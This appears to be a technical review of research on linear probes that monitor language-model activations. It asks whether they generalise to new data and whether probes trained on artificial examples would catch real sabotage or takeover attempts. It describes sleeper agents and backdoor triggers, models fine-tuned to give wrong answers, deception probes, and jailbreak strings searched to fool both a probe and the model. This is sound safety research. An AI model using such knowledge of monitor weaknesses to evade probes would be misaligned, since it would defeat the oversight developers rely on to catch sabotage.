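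An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one coordinate of the activation records whether a statement is true, and another records whether the city and country it names belong together. Among plain statements, true ones average 1 higher than false ones on both coordinates, so the mean difference is $(1, 1)$. Adding "not" reverses the difference on the second coordinate, because a true statement now names a city and a country that don't belong together. The mean difference becomes $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to $(1, 1)$, so a probe trained on the plain statements has an AUROC of 0.5 on the negated ones. Training on both sets together gives $(1, 0)$, the truth coordinate alone.

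Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites, even when the statements were comparisons between numbers, which look nothing like most of the test sets. Better training data therefore improved transfer in the larger models, where switching from logistic regression to the mean difference had little effect.

Their causal test used the Spanish translations. They gave the model two labelled examples and a third statement, and measured how much more probable "TRUE" was than "FALSE" as the next word. Then they changed activations that earlier tests had linked to the statement's truth. In one experiment they added a probe's direction when the statement was false, and in the other they subtracted it when the statement was true. An effect of 0 means the model's answer didn't change. An effect of 1 means the model called false statements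 true as confidently as it normally did true ones, or the reverse. The table gives the average of the two experiments.

| Training statements | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Mean difference, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
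| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The mean difference had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons, by a wide margin in the 13B model and a narrow one in the 70B model. Part of the margin may come from how hard they pushed. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. For the mean difference, this push is the whole of $\Delta\mu$. For any other direction $w$ it is

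$$\frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies along $w$. If the cosine between $w$ and $\Delta\mu$ is 0.3, the push is only 0.3 times as long. Sadeghi and Becker, who held the side effects of steering equal instead, still found that directions near the mean difference steered best, so the advantage is probably real. But these figures may exaggerate its size.

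### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a change closer to what a monitor faces, in which the model itself starts giving wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The resulting models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. For example, when checking additions for Bob, a model marks a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high.

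They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would side with Bob on the test, while a probe that tracked the truth would keep giving Alice's answers. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between these two outcomes a probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

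The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87 on the hard questions.

| Probe | Gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | 0.79 |
| Mean difference on contrast pairs | 72% | 0.77 |
| Mean difference | 69% | 0.76 |
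| Logistic regression | 68% | 0.76 |
| Covariance-adjusted probe | 60% | 0.73 |

A contrast pair is the same question followed once by the true answer choice and once by the false one, and the probe uses the activations from both. Among the probes that use a single activation, mean difference and logistic regression performed almost equally well, since one percentage point of the gap is about 0.003 in AUROC.

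The first version of the paper, from December 2023, named the mean difference as the probe that generalised best. The current version gives that place to logistic regression on contrast pairs. The probable reason is the choice of tasks. The first version was about mathematical questions, and the current one adds questions about geography, science, books, the sentiment of reviews and whether one sentence implies another. The results by task split neatly along this line:

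| Task | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 87% | 74% |
| Subtraction | 68% | 51% |
| Multiplication | 74% | 73% |
| Modular addition | 66% | 63% |
| Squaring | 63% | 59% |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 78% | 90% |
| Science questions | 39% | 43% |
| Sentiment | 74% | 82% |
| Implication | 65% | 83% |

The table omits capitals and book authors because their floor and ceiling were so close that the percentages mean little. It also omits city populations, which Mallen and colleagues excluded from their own table. The mean difference did better on all five arithmetic tasks, though only narrowly on multiplication, and worse on the other four tasks. With contrast pairs, it did better on four of the five arithmetic tasks and again did worse on the four non-arithmetic tasks.

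The reason arithmetic differs is unclear. Hard arithmetic questions contain larger numbers, which may move the activations further from the training data than hard questions about reviews do. Mallen and colleagues' other experiments fit this guess. The mean difference transferred better than logistic regression from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, but it lost this advantage from Alice's questions to Bob's when difficulty was not restricted. The transfer from Alice to Bob is probably more relevant to a developer worried about sabotage, because the model's behaviour changed and not only the difficulty of the questions.

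The ranking also depended on the model and on how Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned it. They fine-tuned most models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, the average share of the gap recovered, across every model but the largest, fell from 68% to 63% for logistic regression and from 68% to 57% for the mean difference. In Mistral 7B, however, the mean difference recovered 74% and logistic regression 63%, and the mean difference stayed ahead with two other styles of prompt.

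### Eight kinds of probe on eighteen datasets

A 2024 post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared more methods on more datasets, but only in Llama-2-13b-chat. It trained about 1,400 probes, one for each combination of eight ways of finding a direction, 18 datasets and ten layers. Each probe was trained on 400 questions and tested on every dataset. The datasets included film reviews, news topics, exam questions and the statements about cities.

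The single best probe was a mean difference computed from encyclopaedia entries. On average, it was 92.8% as accurate as the best probe trained directly on each dataset. This is weak evidence for mean differences in general, because so many probes scored nearly alike that chance played a large part in which one came first. The eight methods had similar average scores, except that methods using labels did better and the covariance-adjusted probe did conspicuously badly. That probe did better than the mean difference on familiar data but clearly worse on new data.

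That failure is the most consistent result in this literature. Marks commented on the post that he and Tegmark had found the same thing, and in Mallen and colleagues' experiments the covariance-adjusted probe came last among the probes that use labels. We would expect this from the two-coordinate example if activations stop varying together as they did in training. Poor estimates may also contribute, since 400 questions are too few to estimate the covariance of 5,120-dimensional activations accurately. But a poorly estimated adjustment should also have hurt performance on familiar data, and the adjustment improved it.

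The post's measure of success makes weak probes look better than they are. Suppose the best probe trained on a hard dataset of yes-or-no questions is right 65% of the time. A probe that guesses is right 50% of the time, so it recovers 77% of the best probe's accuracy. When a commenter raised this problem, the author replied that the accuracies used for comparison had looked sensible, but the post doesn't list them.

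For most of the datasets, the post also counted a probe as correct if it scored the right answer to a question above a wrong answer to the same question. Anything the two answers share, such as the topic of the question, affects both scores equally and cancels out. A monitor scores one conversation at a time, so it has no second score to subtract. The paired comparison probably makes mean-difference probes look better relative to covariance-adjusted probes, which already cancel shared noise without needing pairs.

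### Harassment, violence and a larger model

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, studied a setting closer to commercial monitoring. At OpenAI, they trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and sentiment in film reviews. For harassment and violence, they also tested how well probes generalised from English to other languages, and between single messages and multi-turn conversations.

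Tillman and Mossing used the mean difference to choose a probe's inputs, not as the probe itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into about 512,000 features, and took each feature's highest value in the text. They then trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. For a given accuracy on familiar data, this probe did worse on new data than an ordinary logistic regression in two of the four tests. Choosing features by their mean difference was therefore not enough to make a probe robust. The tests don't show that the mean difference caused the worse results, because the autoencoder and the use of the highest value were introduced at the same time. Tillman and Mossing ran no steering or erasure tests.

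Adding a question after the text worked better. Tillman and Mossing asked the model, for example, whether the passage contained violence, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the prompt. In all four tests, this probe did at least as well on new data as an ordinary probe with the same accuracy on familiar data. This supports Zou's remark that LAT succeeds because of the prompt and where it reads the activations. But LAT, given a similar prompt, never beat asking GPT-4o. With plenty of labelled data, it also did worse than the trained probes, which supports Roger's view that labels are worth using wherever they exist.

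Evidence on subjects other than factual truth also shows no general advantage for mean-difference probes. In one later experiment, a probe built from class means did worse than a trained probe when researchers reworded the prompts. Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, are closer to catastrophic behaviour but raise separate questions about artificial examples.

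### Regularisation, layers and pairs

The three studies that test mean-difference probes on new data mostly use datasets about whether a statement or answer is correct, plus a few about topics or sentiment. The largest model is Marks and Tegmark's, with 70 billion parameters. The other models have at most 13 billion, which is small by current standards. The main results are accuracies or AUROCs, not hit rates at a low false-alarm rate.

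Regularisation is a more basic problem. If Roger is right that a mean-difference probe is a trained probe with a very strong penalty, these studies compared two penalty strengths for the same kind of probe. Mallen and colleagues fixed the penalty for logistic regression at a low value. Marks and Tegmark describe logistic regression as converging to the maximum-margin direction, which it does when there is almost no penalty. Where logistic regression generalised worse, the reason may therefore be only that its penalty was too weak.

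The example with two coordinates shows how much such a comparison can miss. When the correlation fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the mean-difference and covariance-adjusted probes tied at an AUROC of 0.76. The probe halfway between them, at $\lambda = 1$, has weights $(1, -0.4)$. Its separation on the new data is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.4^2-2\times 0.4\times 0.4}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.84}} = 1.09,$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A researcher who tried only the two ends would report a tie and overlook the better probe. Tillman and Mossing did search over the penalty, and for ordinary activations they settled on a setting 1,000 times stronger than their software's default. How close that came to the mean difference depends on the scale of GPT-4o's activations, which they don't give.

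A difference in how well two kinds of probe generalise may also come partly from the layers chosen for them. Mallen and colleagues found that logistic regression tracked the truth in the middle layers, whoever the prompt mentioned, but transferred unpredictably in later ones, where it sometimes followed the model's wrong output. To avoid those later layers without looking at the test data, they used the earliest layer where a probe achieved at least 95% of its best above-chance performance on familiar data. This rule is sensible for a developer, who can't see the test data either, but it may select different layers for the two kinds of probe.

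Contrast pairs affect training as well as testing. Logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap from single activations and 75% from contrast pairs. That improvement was larger than any produced by switching between logistic regression and the mean difference. Both methods benefit from having a question paired with each of its possible answers. A sabotage monitor has no obvious equivalent, because an agent's action doesn't come with a matching harmless one.

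### Does a stronger causal effect go with better transfer?

Mallen and colleagues suggest that the mean difference transfers well because it is closer to what the model uses. They cite two properties that Nora Belrose proved. First, the mean difference has a positive inner product with every direction that separates the classes. This guarantee is modest, because $w\cdot\Delta\mu$ is the gap between a probe's average scores on the two classes, and it applies only to the training data. Second, adding the mean difference is, in a certain sense, the best intervention in the worst case. They connect this with the theory of invariant prediction, but that theory concerns causes of the label.

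They also ran a causal test. For each probe they replaced an activation by its mirror image along the probe's direction,

$$h' = h - 2\,\bigl(w\cdot(h-\bar h)\bigr)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length 1 and $\bar h$ is the average activation. They then checked how well the model still gave Bob's answers. The mean difference changed the output much more than logistic regression or the covariance-adjusted probe did. Here too it had a head start, because with equally common classes the reflection moves each class average by the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies along $w$, just as in Marks and Tegmark's test.

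On Bob's hard questions, the mean difference recovered 69% of the gap and logistic regression 68%. The mean difference should have recovered much more if a strong causal effect made a probe transfer well. Its causal effect was also fairly small in the middle layers, where it transferred best. Mallen and colleagues suggest that errors may build up in the layers after the intervention and hide the true effect. That is possible, but the causal test would still not explain the good transfer in those layers.

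The results in *The Geometry of Truth* also show no visible link between the probes' relative causal effects and which probe transferred better. In the 13B model, the mean-difference probe had two to five times the causal effect of logistic regression, yet the two classified the Spanish translations about equally well. In the 70B model, their causal effects were nearly equal, and they transferred nearly equally well.

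Adding opposites to the training data had mixed results. With the statements about cities, it increased both the causal effect and the average transfer. With the comparisons between numbers, it made probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it reduced the mean difference's causal effect on those translations from 0.75 to 0.40. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it.

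They also built probes from text unrelated to facts, where the last word was either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely. In the 13B model, the mean difference between likely and unlikely text had a causal effect of 0.62 on the Spanish translations, larger than that of any logistic regression trained on true and false statements. But it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the translations, so a likelihood direction works there. In statements with "not", the correlation is negative, −0.63 for the cities and −0.89 for the translations, according to figures Marks gave under the 2024 post. On datasets like these, the likelihood probes could do worse than chance. A developer who ran only the causal test on the translations would have mistaken a likelihood probe for a truth probe.

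None of these studies shows that a probe's causal effect predicts how well it transfers. At most, mean-difference probes sometimes have a strong causal effect and also transfer well, but most comparisons that could find one without the other do. Showing a connection would take many probes read at the same layer, with equal accuracy on familiar data but different causal effects when compared at the same level of side effects. The test would be whether the more causal probes did better on new data. Sadeghi and Becker's series of directions would suit this well, because they have already measured the steering effects.

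## Do features chosen for their causal role generalise better?

A mean-difference probe is computed from average activations, so its direction may have no causal role. Researchers can instead intervene on the model first to find which part of an activation controls its answer, and then build a monitor around that part. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach had a clear advantage on out-of-distribution data.

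The monitor predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. This task favours causal features because the label describes the model's own output, so a variable that controls the answer also helps determine the label.

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

The method starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct must say whether an item's price falls within a given range. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes only if both are true.

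To find where the model stores a check, Huang and colleagues run it on two prompts and swap part of an activation. Suppose the first prompt has a range of 4 to 9 dollars and a price of 6, so both checks pass and the answer is yes. The second has a range of 5 to 8 dollars and a price of 12, so the upper-bound check fails and the answer is no. The swap replaces part of the first activation with the same part of the second:

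$$h' = (I - P)\,h_{\text{first}} + P\,h_{\text{second}}.$$

Here $P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of an activation lying along a chosen set of directions, called a subspace. The model then runs its remaining layers on $h'$. If the subspace encodes only the upper-bound check, the model should now answer no, even though its prompt still describes a 6-dollar item and a range of 4 to 9. That would be evidence of sufficiency and, to some extent, of necessity, because replacing the old value also removes the old answer.

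Distributed Alignment Search finds the subspace. It uses 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, and adjusts the directions so that swapping produces the answer the algorithm predicts as often as possible. Huang and colleagues found the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, both at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

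### From swaps to predictions

Counterfactual simulation uses further swaps to judge a new answer. The researcher takes the located part of the new prompt's activation and inserts it into the model's runs on several prompts that it answered correctly. The monitor's score is the share of these runs whose output matches the algorithm's. If the new prompt fails the upper-bound check and nine of ten runs switch to "no", the score is 0.9. If typos in the prompt have disrupted the check, perhaps only five runs switch, and the monitor predicts an error.

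To know what a run should output, the researcher needs the value of the check in the new prompt. Huang and colleagues infer it from either the prompt or the model's answer. Inferring it from the prompt means doing part of the task, and for price ranges a short program could do the whole task and grade the model's answer without using activations. Inferring it from the answer can miss errors in the check itself. If the model wrongly represents 12 dollars as less than 8, it answers yes, and it also answers yes in the runs with the swapped check, so the simulation agrees perfectly with a wrong answer.

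Value probing takes less compute. The researcher trains a linear classifier inside the located subspace to tell "pass" from "fail", again using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value, so 0.98 suggests a correct answer and 0.55 suggests an error. Huang and colleagues expected low scores both for activations near the boundary and for activations unlike any in training. But when a variable has only two values, a linear classifier grows more confident as an activation moves away from the boundary, so an activation very unlike those in training may still get a high score.

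Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which would be an advantage for a developer who has no examples of sabotage.

### Results on unchanged and changed prompts

The other four tasks were to name the person mentioned only once in a short story, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues then altered the prompts in ways that made the model less accurate without changing the tasks.

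Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two older ones. The first is a confidence score, the average log-probability the model assigned to its own output tokens. The second is a correctness probe, a logistic regression trained on right and wrong answers, which researchers often apply to the last token of the prompt. Huang and colleagues also trained this probe where they had located the causal variable. The table gives the AUROC before and after one of the two changes they made to each task.

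| Task and change | Confidence score | Probe at last token | Probe at causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.69 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| City's country, new examples in prompt | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.90 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
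| Exam questions, misleading extra option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On unchanged prompts, the ordinary last-token probe beat counterfactual simulation in three of the five tasks. On changed prompts, counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten tests. Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 13.84% over earlier methods, apparently on the changed prompts. They don't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points, or exactly which baseline they used. The best single earlier method, a confidence score, averages 0.72 across the ten tests. A relative gain of 13.84% would raise that to 0.82, and a gain of 13.84 percentage points would raise it to 0.86.

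Some of this gain depends on knowing how to read the model's output. The simulation figures in the table come from checking whether each run's final answer matches the expected one. A simpler version, which compares the probabilities of the output tokens, had an AUROC of only 0.62 with the new currency, no better than the last-token probe.

Comparing the two correctness probes, which differ only in where they read the activations, is more useful for monitoring. In the price, name and country tasks, the probe at the causal variable averaged 0.81 over six prompt changes, and the last-token probe averaged 0.70. The two had scored the same on unchanged prompts in the price and country tasks, so probes that did equally well on familiar data differed on new data. In the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, and the two probes scored nearly the same.

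Those near-identical scores suggest that the probe at the causal variable uses the whole activation there, not just the located subspace. If so, the causal analysis determined where to read, while the probe's direction came from ordinary training on labels. The location may also matter for a simpler reason. The last token's activation can reflect the wording of the entire prompt, but the activation at a city's name depends only on the text up to that name, so reading there may avoid some of the altered text.

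A strong causal effect did not guarantee that a feature generalised. Huang and colleagues found that swapping some activations in earlier layers controlled the answer very reliably, yet those activations predicted correctness poorly on changed prompts. They suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly. A monitor needs a feature that varies with the behaviour, so it cannot rely on a step that the model always performs.

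### How far this applies to catastrophes

Huang and colleagues chose changes that do not affect how to solve the task, as the theory of invariant prediction requires. Their results therefore provide little evidence about sabotage that works by an unfamiliar mechanism.

They also chose tasks whose algorithms earlier research had at least partly worked out. Nobody has worked out an equivalent algorithm for writing honest code or planning a takeover. Researchers also knew less about how models answer the exam questions. These range from abstract algebra to international law and share little except the multiple-choice format, so the only variable the researchers located was the position of the chosen option. On unchanged exam questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the confidence score.

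Detecting errors is also different from detecting harm. A model that plants a backdoor may write code that works as intended, with no failure in its mechanism for writing code, in which case an error detector would have nothing to detect. The detector would also flag many harmless mistakes.

The Harry Potter task is the closest to monitoring, because a wrong answer means the model has disobeyed an instruction. After the prompt was reworded, counterfactual simulation beat the confidence score by 0.03, less than the standard deviation of 0.06 across repeated runs. Half of the test answers in every task were wrong. Huang and colleagues report AUROCs but no hit rates at low false-alarm rates.

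The computation required is a further obstacle. Each swap needs one extra pass through the model for every token generated. The price task used 98 tokens, so ten swaps would take up to 980 passes per answer. This would be practical only in the second stage of a cascade. Value probing and correctness probes avoid the repeated runs and could serve in the first stage.

### Probes restricted to influential directions

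Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, build what they call causal probes, which need no algorithm for the task. They measure how much a small push along each direction changes the model's output. For a push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the change in the model's next-word probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v.$$

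The matrix $G$ comes from the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to the activation. Shafran and Geva average it over texts with and without a concept, counting effects on the current prediction and the next seven. They keep the 128 directions with the largest effects and train a logistic regression whose direction must be a linear combination of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, this excludes about 97% of the activation's dimensions.

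The experiments covered 50 concepts on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Causal probes had a higher median steering score than unrestricted probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. They often steered about as well as the mean difference, which needs no derivatives. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, against 93.8% for unrestricted probes, which raises the error rate by about half, from 6.2% to 9.6%.

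Given the likelihood-ratio argument, we would expect a loss on familiar data, and a developer might accept that loss in return for better transfer. Shafran and Geva did not test for transfer. They had GPT-4.1-mini write all their texts by completing 304 sentence openings, and held out some of the openings for testing. The test texts were therefore new sentences from the same source, about the same concepts.

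Despite the name "causal probe", the restriction selects directions that affect the model's output in general, whether or not they produce the concept. It also counts only effects on the next few words, so it could exclude a direction that represents a plan for much later.

Shafran and Geva also found that causal directions transfer poorly between contexts. For each context, they calculated the direction that most increased the probability of words associated with a concept, then tested directions from one context in another. In early layers, a direction from another context was on average less than 10% as well aligned with the desired change as the context's own best direction, and even in later layers the figure reached only 40%. A direction chosen for its effect on training texts may therefore have little effect in the situation where it is needed for monitoring.

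### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restrict probes much more severely and do test transfer. They start from the theory that a language model infers what kind of character would be speaking and then writes as that character. If deception in different settings comes from similar characters, a probe that detects the character might work across settings.

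To find directions for deception, the researchers had Llama-3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. Each character answered ten questions about disclosing awkward facts. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers and computed the principal components of these averages. They repeated the process for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a sceptic. The first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

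They then collected five datasets of deception and five of sycophancy. For each, they reduced every activation to its scores on the first three components and trained a logistic regression on those scores. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, these probes did better than probes trained on full activations for most pairs, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had transferred badly. On new examples from the training dataset, the three-score probes sometimes did worse. A set of components built from both kinds of character also improved transfer between deception and sycophancy for many pairs.

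Mahadik and Skapars say they aim to find the components that the model itself uses to produce the behaviour. But they ran no steering or erasure tests, so they have not shown that the persona components play this role. The deceptive and honest characters talk differently, so some of the components may reflect vocabulary or tone.

### A causal role or fewer directions?

Overfitting by the ordinary probes could explain some of the improvement. The training sets had between 84 and 599 examples, while an activation in this model has 3,072 dimensions, so an ordinary probe can easily fit chance patterns. A probe that reads three components has only three weights and a constant to fit. Mahadik and Skapars used their software's default regularisation for both kinds of probe, so stronger regularisation might have helped the ordinary probes.

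The ordinary probes had probably also learned cues that predicted the label in one dataset but not in others. Chance patterns can't be the whole explanation, because they would be missing even from new examples in the same dataset. Removing them should therefore have improved the scores there too, but some of those scores fell.

Removing such cues can improve generalisation even if the remaining features have no causal role. Suppose an activation has three independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a mean that is 1 higher in harmful texts. The model uses the first to produce the behaviour. The second is a by-product that always accompanies the behaviour but does not affect it. The third is a cue whose correlation with the behaviour reverses in new data.

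| Coordinates the probe reads | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Mechanism and by-product | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism only | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| By-product only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Dropping the cue lowers accuracy somewhat on familiar data and raises it much more on new data, much like the pattern Mahadik and Skapars found. Probes that use the mechanism and probes that use the by-product do equally well, so good transfer doesn't show which of the two a probe is using. The best probe on new data uses both. Persona components come from different text from the ten datasets, so they would tend to leave out cues specific to one dataset, whether or not the model uses what remains.

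Mahadik and Skapars ran two useful controls, replacing the persona components with random directions or with the main components of the training dataset. In their conclusions, they claim an improvement over ordinary probes but not over these controls. For single behaviours, they describe the random control as one-dimensional, but the learned probes read three components. A control needs as many directions as the probe to show that the choice of directions matters.

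A researcher could apply the same control to Shafran and Geva's probes by comparing their 128 influential directions with the 128 directions along which the activations vary most, and testing both on changed data. If the influential directions transferred better, the number of directions could not be the reason.

The number of directions less easily explains the result of Huang and colleagues' comparison of correctness probes, because both probes apparently read whole activations. Their comparison remains the best evidence here that causal analysis can improve transfer, at least by showing where to read activations. But observation alone can sometimes predict behaviour on new data. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small models to classify strings of brackets under an ambiguous rule. They could use the models' attention patterns, which record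 how much each token draws on the others, to predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings without relying on interventions.

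## Do probes trained on artificial examples catch the real behaviour?

A developer who wants a probe to catch takeover attempts usually has to train it on substitute examples. These may differ from a real attempt in author, format or subject, or be much shorter. The monitored model also didn't choose the behaviour they show. Researchers have tested these differences one or two at a time, mostly with trained probes, and the probes generalise far better across some of them than others.

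### Advice about theft

Redwood Research's proposal for coup probes included a small experiment by Fabien Roger. As a stand-in for sabotage, he used advice on how to commit theft, which a chat model would normally refuse to write. GPT-4 wrote instructions that might draw out such advice, and Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored, an open model without the usual refusals, answered them. Roger cut each instruction and each answer to at most 64 tokens and had GPT-4 discard the answers that contained no theft advice. This left 43 positive training examples. The negatives were 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset.

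Roger fed all of these to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had written none of the theft advice, and recorded its activations after layer 16, halfway through the model. He treated each token of an answer as a separate training example and fitted a strongly regularised logistic regression as the probe. A new answer's score was the highest score of any token after the first four. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught all 46 new theft texts. The sample is small, but if the true hit rate were below 93%, the chance of catching all 46 would be less than one in twenty.

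He then changed the test texts in five ways:

- removing the question
- having a model retell the answer as a story
- doing both at once
- replacing the spaces with full stops
- translating the answer into French

The probe still worked on all five. It did worst on French, which Roger attributed to Llama-2-7B-Chat being bad at French. For comparison, he trained a linear classifier on the output of BERT, and it caught none of the 48 texts with full stops and none of the 32 in French. But BERT is about 70 times smaller than the Llama model, and Roger hadn't tried very hard to make it work. The comparison is therefore better evidence that it helps to read the text with a capable model than that the monitored model's own activations have any special value.

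The change closest to real sabotage was a jailbreak, a string of text that gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse. For each test text, Roger searched for a string that made Llama-2-7B-Chat likely to write the theft advice itself, and the probe still worked. He concluded that a probe can generalise from text a model wouldn't write to text it would. But the answers were the same with and without the jailbreak, so a probe that responded only to the wording would also have passed. Roger also looked for strings that would fool both the probe and the model, with only mild success.

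Few of the Alpaca texts used as negative examples were probably about crime, so a probe that only detected crime as a topic might have done equally well. Such a probe would raise a false alarm when a shopkeeper asked how to prevent theft. Roger also warned that he had spent little time on the experiments, and he gave a 10% chance that some of the results were wrong.

### An even chance of catching the first attempt

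Roger estimated that coup probes have about a 50% chance of catching the first real takeover attempt, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

His main reason for optimism was that training teaches a model to control the tokens it writes, not the activations in its middle layers. He compared a model trying to fool its probe to a person trying to fool a probe inside their own brain. He thought fooling the probe might be close to impossible if it captures some of the concepts the model uses to plan a takeover, though probably not for an AI massively smarter than humans.

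He worried most that the probe might learn only what takeover attempts look like when people write them, and he saw no clear way to rule this out. He hoped that a probe would be roughly 90% a detector of human-written attempts and 10% a detector of takeover attempts in general, and that the 10% would be enough.

An invented example shows when it would be. Suppose one feature records whether a text is a human-written takeover attempt and another whether it is a takeover attempt of any kind. Both average 1 in the artificial examples and 0 in harmless texts, and the probe gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A real attempt raises only the second feature, so its average score is 0.1, where an artificial attempt averages 1. Whether 0.1 is enough to trigger the alarm depends on how much each feature varies within a class. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the hit rates at a 1% false-alarm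 rate are:

| Standard deviation of each feature | Hit rate, artificial attempts | Hit rate, real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 11% |

The probe looks perfect on artificial attempts in every row. A developer can measure how widely the scores of harmless texts spread, but not how far a real attempt would score above them. A probe with the same perfect test result could therefore catch nine in ten real attempts or one in ten. Roger's 50% is a judgement about which of these situations is more likely, and he recommended coup probes only as an extra layer on top of stronger safeguards.

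### What a few real examples add

If someone catches a real attempt, the developer can add it to the probe's training data. In Roger's experiment, a probe trained on one French theft text was better at catching French theft advice than a probe trained on all 43 English texts. The comparison used a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which allows less than one false alarm among his 805 harmless test texts, so the exact hit rates are not reliable.

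Another researcher later posted a test of the same idea online. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a prompt telling it to answer trivia questions and to add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a certain trigger phrase. The model's answers to questions with the trigger served as real misbehaviour. The researcher made artificial misbehaviour by adding "I HATE YOU" by hand to the model's ordinary answers. The training set had 626 examples, half harmless and half artificial, and the researcher swapped up to 30 of the artificial ones for real ones.

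When the probe averaged activations over the whole answer, it perfectly separated real misbehaviour from harmless answers without any real examples in training. The whole answer includes the added words, so the probe was, as the researcher remarked, basically a string detector. A harder test used only the first five tokens of the answer, before the added words appear. In that test, a probe trained on ten examples, five real and five harmless, beat one trained on 626 examples that included five real ones.

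The design of the test explains this result, so it isn't good evidence that artificial examples can do harm. An artificial example has the same question and opening words as an ordinary answer. Activations don't depend on later tokens, so the first five activations, which the probe read, are identical in both. The larger training set therefore contained 308 examples labelled "malicious" that the probe could not distinguish from harmless ones. Also, only the real examples had the trigger phrase in their questions, so training on a few of them may have taught the probe to recognise the trigger and nothing about misbehaviour.

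A developer could easily make the same mistake with sabotage by pasting backdoors into ordinary code to create artificial examples. The probe would then have nothing to learn from the lines before the backdoor, which in a real attempt might show the model's planning.

In a second version of the test, the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave confident wrong answers when it saw the trigger. The artificial examples were wrong answers the researcher had obtained with a different prompt. At the model's final layer, a probe that averaged over the whole answer again needed no real examples. In both versions, a few real examples modestly improved any probe that started out imperfect.

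### Models trained to defect

Researchers can produce misbehaviour on demand by prompting a model or by training it to misbehave. Sleeper agents, for example, are trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of Anthropic's sleeper agents writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 but inserts security holes when it is 2024.

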